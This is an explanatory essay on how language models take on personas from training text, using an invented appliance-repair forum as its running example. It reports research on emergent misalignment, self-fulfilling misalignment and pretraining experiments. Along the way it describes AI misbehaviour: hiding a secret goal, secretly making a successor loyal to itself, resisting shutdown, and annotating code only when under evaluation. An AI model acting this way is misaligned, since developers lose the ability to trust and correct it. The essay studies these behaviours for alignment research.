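# How language models take on personas from their training text, and what training on one community's writing does to their stated goals

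## How language models are trained, and what a persona is

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model learns its probabilities from a huge amount of writing by many people, so it can write as many different characters, such as a physicist, a sports reporter, or an angry customer. Researchers call such a character a persona. Developers of chat products mostly want one persona, a helpful assistant, and work hard to get it. But anyone with access to a model can also train it further on the writing of a single community, such as the posts of one internet forum. The model may then pick up only the community's manner of speaking, or it may also adopt the community's opinions or aims and begin to act on them, and it is not obvious which will happen. Telling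 these cases apart requires a rough understanding of how training works.

### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Most of the models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, use a list of 250,624 entries.

On an invented forum for people who mend old household appliances and disapprove of buying new ones, a member called Marta asks whether a fifteen-year-old washing machine with a noisy drum is worth saving. A regular called Oldspanner answers, "Only a binner would scrap it. New bearings cost twelve pounds." On this forum, a "binner" is someone who throws things away. During training, the model receives the thread up to the word "twelve" and gives every token on its list a probability of coming next. If it gives "pounds" a probability of 0.6, the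 training program computes a penalty of about 0.5, the negative natural logarithm of 0.6. If the probability were only 0.01, the penalty would be about 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty slightly smaller next time.

The same thing happens at every position in the thread. Over a text of T tokens, training pushes down the average penalty

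L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it on the strength of everything before. Nothing in the formula depends on whether Oldspanner is right about the bearings, or whether his view of binners is fair. It depends only on what he wrote. And to do well on the word "binner", the model has to make use of the fact that this is a repair forum and that a regular is speaking.

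### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a convenient example because it documents every stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining these models took up to 5.9 trillion tokens and, together with selecting the data, used over 90 percent of the computing budget. About 76 percent of the text came from web pages, 14 percent from academic documents and 7 percent from computer code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04 percent.

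Much of the text on web pages is personal writing or conversation. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens by format in *Organize the Web*. They found that personal blogs made up 22.9 percent, comment sections and discussion forums 8.3 percent, and question-and-answer forums 0.8 percent. How much of this reaches a model depends on the developer's quality filter. One widely used filter raised the share of comment sections and discussion forums to 12.4 percent, while another cut it to 4.4 percent.

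Language models no longer train only on text written by people. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and four smaller ones on 22 trillion, and about 10 trillion tokens of the training text were synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. Machine-written text has its own mannerisms. When the K2 Team had an OpenAI model write programming exercises, 73 percent of them ended with "Good luck!", and the team had to remove the phrase.

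A base model is a model that has gone through pretraining but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Increasingly, base models have already seen chatbot conversations, although the term suggests otherwise. For example, the pretraining text of K2-Horizon includes 32 million documents made from conversations between users and assistants, some formatted as interviews or screenplays.

Midtraining comes next. It is a shorter period of next-token prediction on documents the developer has picked more carefully. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the other two that is shorter than the first and longer than the second. Sizes differ widely. Olmo 3 had 100 billion tokens of midtraining, under 2 percent of its pretraining, while K2-Horizon had about 1.9 trillion. *Priming Base Models for Agentic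 Post-Training* (2026) puts the figure for leading coding models at hundreds of billions. Forum text appears at this stage too, but not always in its original form. About 5.9 percent of Olmo 3's midtraining consisted of Reddit threads that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions, which keep the facts in a thread but lose the writers' voices.

Continued pretraining uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but it starts from an existing model, either a base model or a finished assistant, and trains it on a chosen body of text. This is the natural way to train a model on one community's writing. The amount of text is usually small compared with the original pretraining data. If the repair forum has 100,000 posts of 200 tokens each, its whole archive is 20 million tokens, about one part in 300,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Such a small amount matters because it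 comes late in training and consistently pushes the model in the same direction.

The remaining stages, together called post-training, turn a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations, each containing a user's request and the kind of reply the developer wants. It still learns by predicting tokens, but the penalty usually applies only to the reply. Ettinger and colleagues trained the larger of their two reasoning models on about 2.25 million examples, going through the set twice. Other models wrote most of the replies. Only 290 of the examples, roughly one in 7,800, dealt with the model's own identity, and the team removed replies that identified the speaker as another developer's model. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 330 billion tokens at this stage, more than three times as many as Olmo 3 used in all of midtraining.

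In preference training, the model receives two replies to the same request, one marked as better, and the update makes that reply more probable relative to the other. People can mark the better reply, but for Olmo 3's reasoning models, the reply from a strong model always counted as better than the reply from a much weaker model in the same family. Training used 200,000 pairs and went through them once.

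In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers instead of copying text. It writes several answers to a prompt, a checking program or another model scores them, and the update raises the probability of answers that beat the group's average. The developer supplies only the prompts and the means of scoring. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, there were about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Any voice the model has at this point either came from earlier training or happened to score well.

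### What makes training heavy

Later sections describe some models as heavily trained on a community's writing. How heavy the training is depends on the number of tokens, the number of passes over them, and how many of the model's weights are allowed to change. For example, three passes over the repair forum's 20 million tokens make 60 million tokens of training, but the second and third passes repeat the same text.

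Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. It needs a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shorter dimension is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA adjusts 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning.

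LoRA is popular because it needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, but it produces a different model. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared the two methods on continued pretraining with code and mathematical text. LoRA learned less, and raising the rank did not close the gap. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined the changed weight matrices and found that LoRA added strong new directions that full fine-tuning did not, and that these directions caused much of the model's forgetting. So when training on a community's writing seems to have left a model's goals unchanged, it is worth checking how much the training method allowed the model to change.

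### The model and the Assistant

A persona is a character a model can write as, with its own style, beliefs, goals and habits of reasoning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting how a forum discussion will continue requires simulating the people in it, including their goals and temperaments. Marta and Oldspanner are personas in this sense.

The Assistant, which answers users in a chat product, is also a persona. The user's message goes into a document laid out as a dialogue, and the model predicts what the character called the Assistant will write next. A base model can already do a rough version of this. In early work that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Post-training then refines this character, according to the view that Marks and colleagues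 defend, which they call the persona selection model.

The model itself is a set of weights and a procedure for turning text into probabilities. It can produce Oldspanner in one document and the Assistant in the next. Marks and colleagues consider it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the model, but sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do with characters in a novel. Whether or not one accepts that view, the distinction helps in thinking about the effects of training. Further training on the repair forum will almost certainly make the model better at producing Oldspanner, but it may or may not affect the Assistant, which is the only character that users of a chat product meet.

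### What a model says, what it writes while reasoning, and what it does

The easiest way to look for a change in the Assistant is to ask it what it wants. Its answer, whether in a questionnaire or in conversation, is its stated goal. The model produces this answer by predicting tokens, as it does all its text. Researchers disagree about how far such answers can be trusted. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that post-trained models describe their own personalities in a stable and coherent way, but that these descriptions only weakly predict what the models do, and that giving a model a persona did not reliably change its behaviour. Other researchers have found that stated preferences do predict behaviour in particular settings. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that a model's account of itself reflects a general theory of how AI assistants behave, which could explain both results.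 Such an account will often be right because assistants resemble one another, but it need not draw on any knowledge of the model in question.

The second place to look is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It is attractive as evidence because it can contain considerations that the answer leaves out. But it is also learned text. Olmo 3 trained on example reasoning from other models, and a model may reason in a certain style because its examples did. Marks and colleagues started a reasoning passage for Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, with an unfinished sentence saying, roughly, that it must not reveal its secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI, and that it would keep this hidden. It then gave the user an ordinary helpful reply. The model had supplied the goal that a character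 in that position would be expected to have, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training had given the Assistant any such goal.

A model's conduct includes the code it writes, the tools it uses and the options it picks. A latent behaviour is a disposition that shows in a model's choices, actions or internal activity without being stated. One mundane example comes from the K2 Team, which trained its models on millions of recorded coding sessions in which the project always sat in a folder named "workspace". In later tests with the project elsewhere, the model kept looking for that folder. On tasks that did not give the location, it used twice as many commands and its success rate fell by 40 percent. No document contained an instruction to prefer that folder, and the team found the habit by watching the model work.

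The three kinds of evidence can point in different directions. Suppose researchers train a chat model on the whole of the repair forum. Afterwards it calls people "binners" and, when asked what it wants, says it wants to keep machines out of landfill and stop people buying new ones. The researchers then give it a budget and a purchasing tool and put it in charge of a hundred broken appliances. It orders seventy replacements and thirty repairs, just as it did before the forum training, and its chain of thought still considers price and delivery time, with an occasional "binner". Both measurements are correct. The training changed the model's vocabulary and stated goals but not its purchases. The reverse could also happen. A model could profess no interest in repair yet order twice as many repairs as it did before. Researchers could miss that change if they only interviewed the model or had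 not kept the earlier purchase records.

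## Theory: why predicting what people write produces characters

Pretraining rewards a model only for accurate prediction. Different people continue the same sentence differently, so a model predicts better if it infers who is writing. Several writers developed this observation into a theory between 2022 and 2026. The theory gives good reason to expect that a model trained on a forum will write convincingly as its members, but much weaker reason to expect that the Assistant will become like them.

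### Working out who is writing

Suppose a model reads posts from many forums with the names and headings stripped out, and one post in a hundred comes from the repair forum. After the words "Only a", members of that forum write "binner" 10 percent of the time, and everyone else writes it 0.01 percent of the time. A model with no idea who is writing can do no better than average the two:

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011.

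If the next word is in fact "binner", the penalty is 6.8. A model certain that a member was writing would have paid only 2.3. The general rule is

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(author type | text so far) × p(next token | author type, text so far),

where the sum runs over all the types of author. Good prediction therefore takes a good guess about the author and a good imitation of each type. Averaged over enough text, a correct guess can only lower the penalty or leave it unchanged, and nobody has to label the authors for this to hold.

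Bayes' rule gives the best possible guess about whether an author belongs to the repair forum community. Before the model has read anything, the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose the model then reads five earlier posts by the same author, each three times as likely to come from a member as from anyone else, perhaps because the post mentions bearings or mocks warranties. Each post multiplies the odds by three, so after all five they are 243 to 99, a probability of 71 percent.

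| Posts read | Odds for A | Probability of A | Penalty if the next word is "binner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 6.8 |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% | 5.8 |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 99 | 99.8% | 2.3 |

The example overstates the evidence by treating every post as entirely new. Five posts about the same washing machine overlap, so the fifth adds less than the first. Something similar happens when a model takes on a persona after reading examples of it in a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the logarithm of the odds as b + γN^(1−α), where N is the number of examples, b reflects the starting odds and α sets how quickly extra examples lose value. With α at zero, this is the repair forum calculation, and A becomes the more likely community at the fifth post. If α were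 0.5, that would take eighteen posts. The formula's predictions of when models would switch persona had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual switch points.

The argument shows only that a network gets a lower penalty if it has some equivalent of a guess about the author, and that training pushes towards lower penalties. The network need not keep a list of communities and multiply odds to make this guess. Whether networks actually form such a guess has to be tested empirically.

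Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a simple case to test whether a network trained only on text learns to represent the kind of author who wrote it. He invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed a different set, and some believed everything in both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. The articles it produced fell into the three types in roughly equal shares. A simple classifier could identify the author type 98 percent of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first kind of author, it wrote that author's propositions 89 percent of the time.

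The network as a whole had no consistent opinion about the invented world, but each author it imitated did. Andreas cited a parallel in real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and predicted whether the rating was high or low with 92 percent accuracy. Setting the unit to one extreme or the other made the network write praise or complaints.

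Andreas's account also helps to explain why style and opinion might occur together. In his example, a model has just written that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone in the training text believes this, but to continue plausibly the model has to estimate what else such a person would believe. Similarly, a model prompted with the word "binner" may express distrust of extended warranties, if the two appeared together in its training text. A model may also fail to keep a character consistent. In one of Andreas's samples, from a 2022 model, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet their mother always made it for them.

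### From authors to the Assistant

A character in a model's output is less settled than a forum member, who is the same person from one post to the next. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling the model a simulator and its characters simulacra. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything in a world but have no stake in what happens. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds adopted these terms in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) and illustrated them with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot does not choose one at the start. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and regenerates the reply several times, the chatbot may name different objects that all fit those answers.

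Shanahan and colleagues think roles work in the same way. A conversation is compatible with many characters at any point, and each new line rules some of them out, much as each post shifted the odds in the table. The one exception they mention is that a model could write down its object in a monologue the user does not see. This exception has since become more important, because reasoning models routinely write such monologues and so can commit to a character early, which the chatbots of 2023 mostly could not do.

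On this view, a user who coaxes threats out of a chatbot has not uncovered its true self, because it has none and is "role-play all the way down". Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and they thought role-play could still do harm. Once a character can send email, they observe, the difference between pretending to do something and doing it starts to look a little moot.

At first, language models had little text from which to learn the Assistant character. Physicists and sports reporters had written millions of pages, but almost nothing had been written by a helpful AI assistant. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the character was underspecified at the outset and that models filled it in partly from what people wrote about language models. One reader of the essay raised the concern that many different characters, including some that are only pretending,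 could give acceptable answers throughout post-training, and that text about misbehaving AI might influence which of them a model ends up with. Another reader, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, agreed with nearly all of the essay but doubted that discussing possible future problems with AI has a substantial effect.

Marks and colleagues combine these ideas in the persona selection model. In their account, pretraining leaves the model with a range of possible characters, and post-training changes how likely each one is to be the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of person would give that reply to that request. Training on the example shifts probability toward characters who would give that reply. This would account for emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in a broad range of situations after fine-tuning on a narrow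 set of bad examples, such as code with security holes. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is more likely than most to be malicious. The theory can also explain why the broad misbehaviour does not appear when the training requests openly ask for insecure code, since someone who writes it on request is merely being obedient.

### Is fine-tuning a form of Bayes' rule?

Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version of this view somewhat too strong. In that version, fine-tuning is just conditioning on the training examples, so the fine-tuned model makes the predictions the original would make after updating on them as evidence. If that were right, anyone could work out the effect of training on a forum's archive from a calculation like the one in the table. The arithmetic of training gives independent reasons to agree with Marks and colleagues.

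Imagine a model with a single adjustable number, θ, the logarithm of the odds that an author belongs to community A, and let π be the corresponding probability. Training on one post by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, changes θ by

η × (q − π),

where η is a step size chosen by the developer and q is the probability that Bayes' rule would give after the same post. The sign is always right, because q exceeds π exactly when the post is likelier to come from A. The size is another matter. Starting from a probability of 1 percent, a post three times likelier from A gives a q of 2.9 percent, so with a step size of 1 the log odds rise by 0.019. Bayes' rule would raise them by 1.1. From a starting probability of 50 percent, the training step is 0.25 and the Bayesian step is still 1.1. Training of this kind is therefore especially slow to promote a character that the model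 considers improbable.

Under Bayes' rule, rereading the same post changes nothing, but gradient descent moves θ on every pass and, given enough passes, will approach certainty from a single post. The order of the evidence also makes no difference under Bayes' rule, whereas text seen late in training can outweigh much larger amounts seen earlier. Making three passes over the repair forum at the end of training therefore has no Bayesian counterpart.

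Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, and the effect of training depends partly on which of them it can change. In experiments described in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on examples of an unsafe persona but let only three consecutive layers of the network change. The persona spread from the subjects in the training examples to other subjects, and this spread was weaker when the trainable layers were deeper in the network, for all ten pairs of subjects they compared. On a strict conditioning view, the choice of layers should not matter, because it is not evidence about the Assistant's character. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at imitating characters, rather than only changing which one it imitates. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o playing assigned personas gave the most extreme answers to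 a questionnaire 19 percent of the time before training on insecure code and 73 percent of the time afterward.

A more basic difficulty is that the model needs separate estimates of how people write on a forum page and how the Assistant writes in a chat. The repair forum's archive is direct evidence for the first, but it affects the second only if something in the model connects the two. A model could drive its penalty on the archive as low as possible by learning how people write on the forum, without learning that the Assistant writes the same way.

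Post-training can shape the Assistant while leaving a model's handling of other text much as it was in the base model. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, the model treated it as a fragment of a programming notebook and continued with the file's technical details. This suggests that format matters a great deal in studies that train models on a community's writing. Raw threads are indirect evidence about the Assistant at best, but the same words formatted as the Assistant's replies in a chat are direct evidence.

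The persona selection model can explain either result of training on a forum's posts. If the Assistant doesn't change, a supporter can say the language model treated the posts as evidence only about forum members. If it does change, the supporter can say the language model treated them as evidence about the Assistant. A proper test would require the theory to predict which will happen before anyone trains the language model.

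### Imitation and description

A community's writing can also affect the Assistant through learning from description. When a model learns to write "binner" by predicting Oldspanner's posts, it is learning by imitation. But suppose members of the repair forum often complain that AI shopping agents always buy new. No AI is writing in those threads, so the model has no AI to imitate. It may still learn from the complaints that AI shopping agents always buy new, and if the Assistant later has to play one, it may do the same.

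For most communities, it hardly matters whether a model imitates the members or the AI they describe, because they seldom write about AI. But if a model is trained on a forum about the dangers of AI, imitating the members will make it sound like a person worried about AI, while imitating the AI they describe may make it behave in the ways they fear.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of learning from description. The researchers invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. One, called Pangolin, answers in German. They fine-tuned models on statements about these habits, without any examples of the chatbots' replies, and then asked the models how each chatbot would reply to a given input. The detailed results are more mixed than the summary by Marks and colleagues, who describe a plain success in which a model told to respond as Pangolin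 responds in German.

When the training text repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the largest model, a version of GPT-3, behaved correctly in at most 6 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent without this training. With 300 differently worded statements instead, the figure rose to 17 percent. It reached about 37 percent when the training text also included examples of three other chatbots acting as described, which could teach the model that a chatbot's behaviour matches its description. Even then, success varied widely between habits. The largest model always produced the stock phrase expected of one chatbot and gave correct antonyms 70 percent of the time, but it never answered in German as Pangolin. German appeared on most inputs only in a harder test, and only with one wording of the prompt. In that test, the prompt referred to the chatbot by a description, such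 as the name of its maker, so the model had to combine information from two documents. It is unclear why this worked better than naming Pangolin.

These were models from 2020 and 2023, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. Marks and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which a more recent model was given documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only when under evaluation, and it then did so.

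Even the smallest models that Berglund and colleagues tested learned to recall what a chatbot does, but they were poor at behaving that way. A model may therefore be able to recite a forum's account of AI without acting on it.

The source of a claim also affected whether models repeated it. In one experiment, two invented news outlets disagreed about 60 chatbots, and for 40 of them the training text showed which outlet was right. When the better outlet was right three quarters of the time, the model gave that outlet's version for 92 percent of the remaining chatbots. If this carries over to real text, a community with a poor record of accuracy will have less influence on what a model learns about AI. But the experiment measured only recall, and early attempts to extend it to behaviour were inconclusive.

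The third finding is that a description with little visible effect can still make a behaviour common enough for later reinforcement learning to strengthen it. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small model for writing positive film reviews, and rewarded it roughly ten times as much for answering in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 updates, models trained on documents about Pangolin replied in German 88 percent of the time. Models trained on the same text without those documents never learned to reply in German.

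A model can also learn a behavior faster if it has already read a description of it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a model first learned from documents that a chatbot called Axolotl replies with words beginning with a vowel. Researchers then trained it in rounds on such replies. It reached in four rounds the level that a model without the documents reached in seven. By analogy, a model trained on a forum's descriptions of a kind of AI could become that kind of AI more readily when post-training happens to reward some of that AI's habits.

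Models weigh descriptions and examples more carefully when both are in the prompt. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) compared six models with a reference predictor that combines both kinds of evidence. When allowed to reason in writing, four of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as well as the reference. When the prompt specified what would be true if the description were wrong, models that reasoned also relied less on a description that the examples contradicted. Opus 4.6 did worse without written reasoning. Ordinary training on a forum's archive involves no such reasoning, so the model never has to consider whether a post has any bearing on the Assistant.

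### Whether the Assistant explains everything

Researchers who knew everything about the Assistant's character might still be unable to predict everything a chat product does, because the model that produces the character could have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues leave open whether it does and describe a range of positions.

The shoggoth view is at one end, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories that popular drawings show holding up a friendly mask. On this view, the model itself has goals, possibly very strange ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. On the view at the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program, and any goals in the output belong to the character. Changing the Assistant's character would then be enough to change the product's goals. If the shoggoth view is right, training on a community's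 writing could change the Assistant's character without changing the model's own goals.

The router view lies between them. Post-training may give the model a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and this mechanism can serve an aim that none of the characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a liar, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, users would be deceived even though neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics and Alice is never asked.

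There are reasons to expect imitated characters to account for most of a model's behaviour. By the end of pretraining, a model can already imitate a huge variety of people pursuing goals, and adapting that ability is probably easier than building a new one. Post-training also consists largely of conversations in which a helpful person could plausibly have written the replies. But programs can also learn to pursue goals without imitating people. Some have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone. As developers devote more training to reinforcement learning, the share of behaviour that comes from imitated characters could shrink. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though they offer this as an impression, not a measurement.

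Their most striking evidence comes from an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in the user's voice. In the message, the user promised to set one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and the text broke off just before the result. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, a task the model had shown a preference for in earlier tests. Tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions, which paired five preferred tasks with five disliked ones and swapped the sides of the coin. The base model from which Sonnet 4.5 was made typically gave each side a probability of about 50 percent.

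A model that only predicted text would have no reason to favour heads, so the result is evidence against the idea that post-trained models are still pure predictors. It does not show which alternative is right. On the shoggoth view, the model may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters, including the user. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

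A more mundane explanation is that the model may be avoiding dangerous text. The disliked task in the published example is also dangerous, and post-trained models avoid some dangerous text whoever is supposed to be writing it. When Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening of a recipe for anthrax with no chat around it, it always changed the subject. Pairing a favourite task with a tedious but harmless one would help to separate a preference about outcomes from an aversion to dangerous text.

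On any of these readings, training aimed at the Assistant's lines changed what the model wrote for another character. If the effect also works in the other direction, a model trained on Oldspanner's posts could carry some of his views into the Assistant's replies, even if it never saw the Assistant express them.

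## Pretraining experiments: changing what the corpus says about AI

Much of what people have written about intelligent machines describes them going wrong. In novels and films they turn on their makers, and researchers who worry about AI write at length about systems that might deceive their developers or resist a shutdown. Language models are trained on a good deal of this writing. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models become misaligned, meaning they act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, partly because they learn from text that says AIs behave this way. The researcher Alex Turner set out the idea under this name in March 2025.

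The clean way to test whether this happens is to pretrain several models on text that differs only in what it contains about AI. Studying released chat models cannot settle the question, because nobody has, for example, an otherwise identical version of Claude trained without any text about the Terminator.

### Training the same model on different text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on four models with 6.9 billion weights each. Each was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained on another 50 billion tokens. A model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers could afford only one run per condition, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

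The researchers trained the unfiltered model on the web text as it was. For the filtered model, they removed nearly everything about AI. They trained the other two models on the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total, or 5.5 billion tokens. One model's documents depict AIs misbehaving, and the other's depict AIs behaving well.

The filter used a list of words to remove any page containing a term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet". It removed a page that mentioned a robot or an AI only if the page also contained a negative word such as "kills" or "manipulates". This removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text and 7.9 percent of the midtraining text, and extra copies of other pages replaced it. Tice and colleagues accepted many false positives in order to miss as little as possible. For example, "transformer", the name of the neural network design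 behind language models, was enough on its own to remove a page, so the filter would probably also have removed a thread on the repair forum about the transformer in a microwave oven.

To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Of these, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcast transcripts and 1,503 from a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In a typical question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals their developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own preferences. That question is based on a passage in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI.

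Other models wrote the synthetic documents, basing them on the article questions. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents included news reports, research papers, lectures and film synopses. The researchers made no documents for the textbook questions, so they could check whether any effect spread beyond the situations in the training text.

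Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45 percent of the article questions and 40 percent of the textbook questions. The filtered model did so on 31 and 22 percent. With misalignment documents added, the figures were 51 and 40 percent, and with alignment documents they were 9 and 6 percent.

The alignment documents had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, while the misalignment documents had a small effect that did not. This asymmetry is surprising because the hypothesis began as a worry about bad examples. One possible reason is that the alignment documents often show an AI weighing the misaligned action and then rejecting it, so the model learns something about both options.

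The filtered model provides the only evidence here about text that people actually wrote, but position bias complicates its comparison with the unfiltered model. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent regardless of its other tendencies. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias toward choosing options by position. Some of the gap between its 45 percent and the filtered model's 31 percent may therefore come from that bias, and only the rest from a tendency to predict that AIs behave badly.

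### Adding the documents late, and then post-training

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only near the end of training. For some models, they added the documents during midtraining. For others, they continued pretraining after midtraining for another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from repeated midtraining text. Each model trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a tenth as many as in the main experiment.

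All the models then went through the same post-training, closely modelled on that of Olmo 3. It consisted of two passes over 2.15 million example conversations, then training on about 270,000 preference pairs, with no reinforcement learning. In the table, the post-trained models have a standing instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Synthetic documents | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
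|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| None, filtered text | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Misalignment, at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Alignment, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| Alignment, at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

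In the base models, a small number of documents late in training had more effect than a large number spread throughout. The late timing explains only part of this. One model was trained on misalignment documents only in midtraining. Another was trained on the same documents in midtraining after already being trained on ten times as many, yet it ended up 16 points less misaligned on the article questions. The second model's misalignment rate fell steeply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although misalignment documents made up the same share of its training data as before. Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in the setup and have no explanation.

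After post-training, the same model chose the misaligned action on 21 percent of the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model, which was trained on no synthetic documents. It also chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model on the textbook questions and under each of the four instructions the researchers tried. Taken alone, this would suggest that developers should train their models on stories about misaligned AI.

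Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have argued about toxic text in pretraining. That may be right, but their own post-training data fits the explanation poorly. Its safety examples mostly dealt with people misusing a chatbot, for example by asking for dangerous information, so they did little to target the deception and power-seeking that the test questions cover. The models trained on misalignment documents late stayed worse than the unfiltered model, at 42 and 43 percent. Training on documents about misaligned AIs therefore made the finished assistant better or worse depending on the timing, though with one run per condition, chance could account for some of this.

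The results for alignment documents are more orderly. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout and the model trained on them only at the very end both chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time. For the second model, that was an increase from 1 percent before post-training. Post-training generally narrowed the differences between the models. The gap between the two models trained on documents at the very end shrank from 73 percentage points to 33.

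Under the same instruction, two publicly available models of similar size also chose the misaligned action at low rates, Olmo 2 on 8 percent of the article questions and Olmo 3 on 13 percent. Neither was trained on the alignment documents. Both were generally stronger models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that developers can reach a low misalignment rate on this test without changing what the corpus says about AI.

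Alignment documents also gave no protection against emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports, and all of them became broadly misaligned. After the financial training, the model with alignment documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. More ordinary fine-tuning, on multiple-choice questions and Python programming, left the models about as aligned as they had been after post-training.

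### What invented documents leave open

In every synthetic document, an AI makes the decision that the researchers chose in advance. Little of the writing on a forum about the dangers of AI resembles this. Its members argue about whether an AI would deceive anyone, propose ways to prevent it, correct one another's mathematics and go off topic.

The documents, written in the style of news reports and film synopses, also don't come from a community whose members the model could imitate. A forum member who has spent years worrying about deceptive machines would presumably choose the honest option in nearly all of the 4,174 questions. Without such a person to imitate, the experiment measures the effect of reading descriptions of AI, with almost none of the effect of imitating the people who write them.

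The amount of training text was also unusually large. The documents in the main experiment totaled 5.5 billion tokens, equal to 275 copies of the whole repair forum archive. They also closely matched the test. For each article question, thousands of documents covered the same dilemma, and the textbook questions, though new, involved much the same kinds of risk as the documents.

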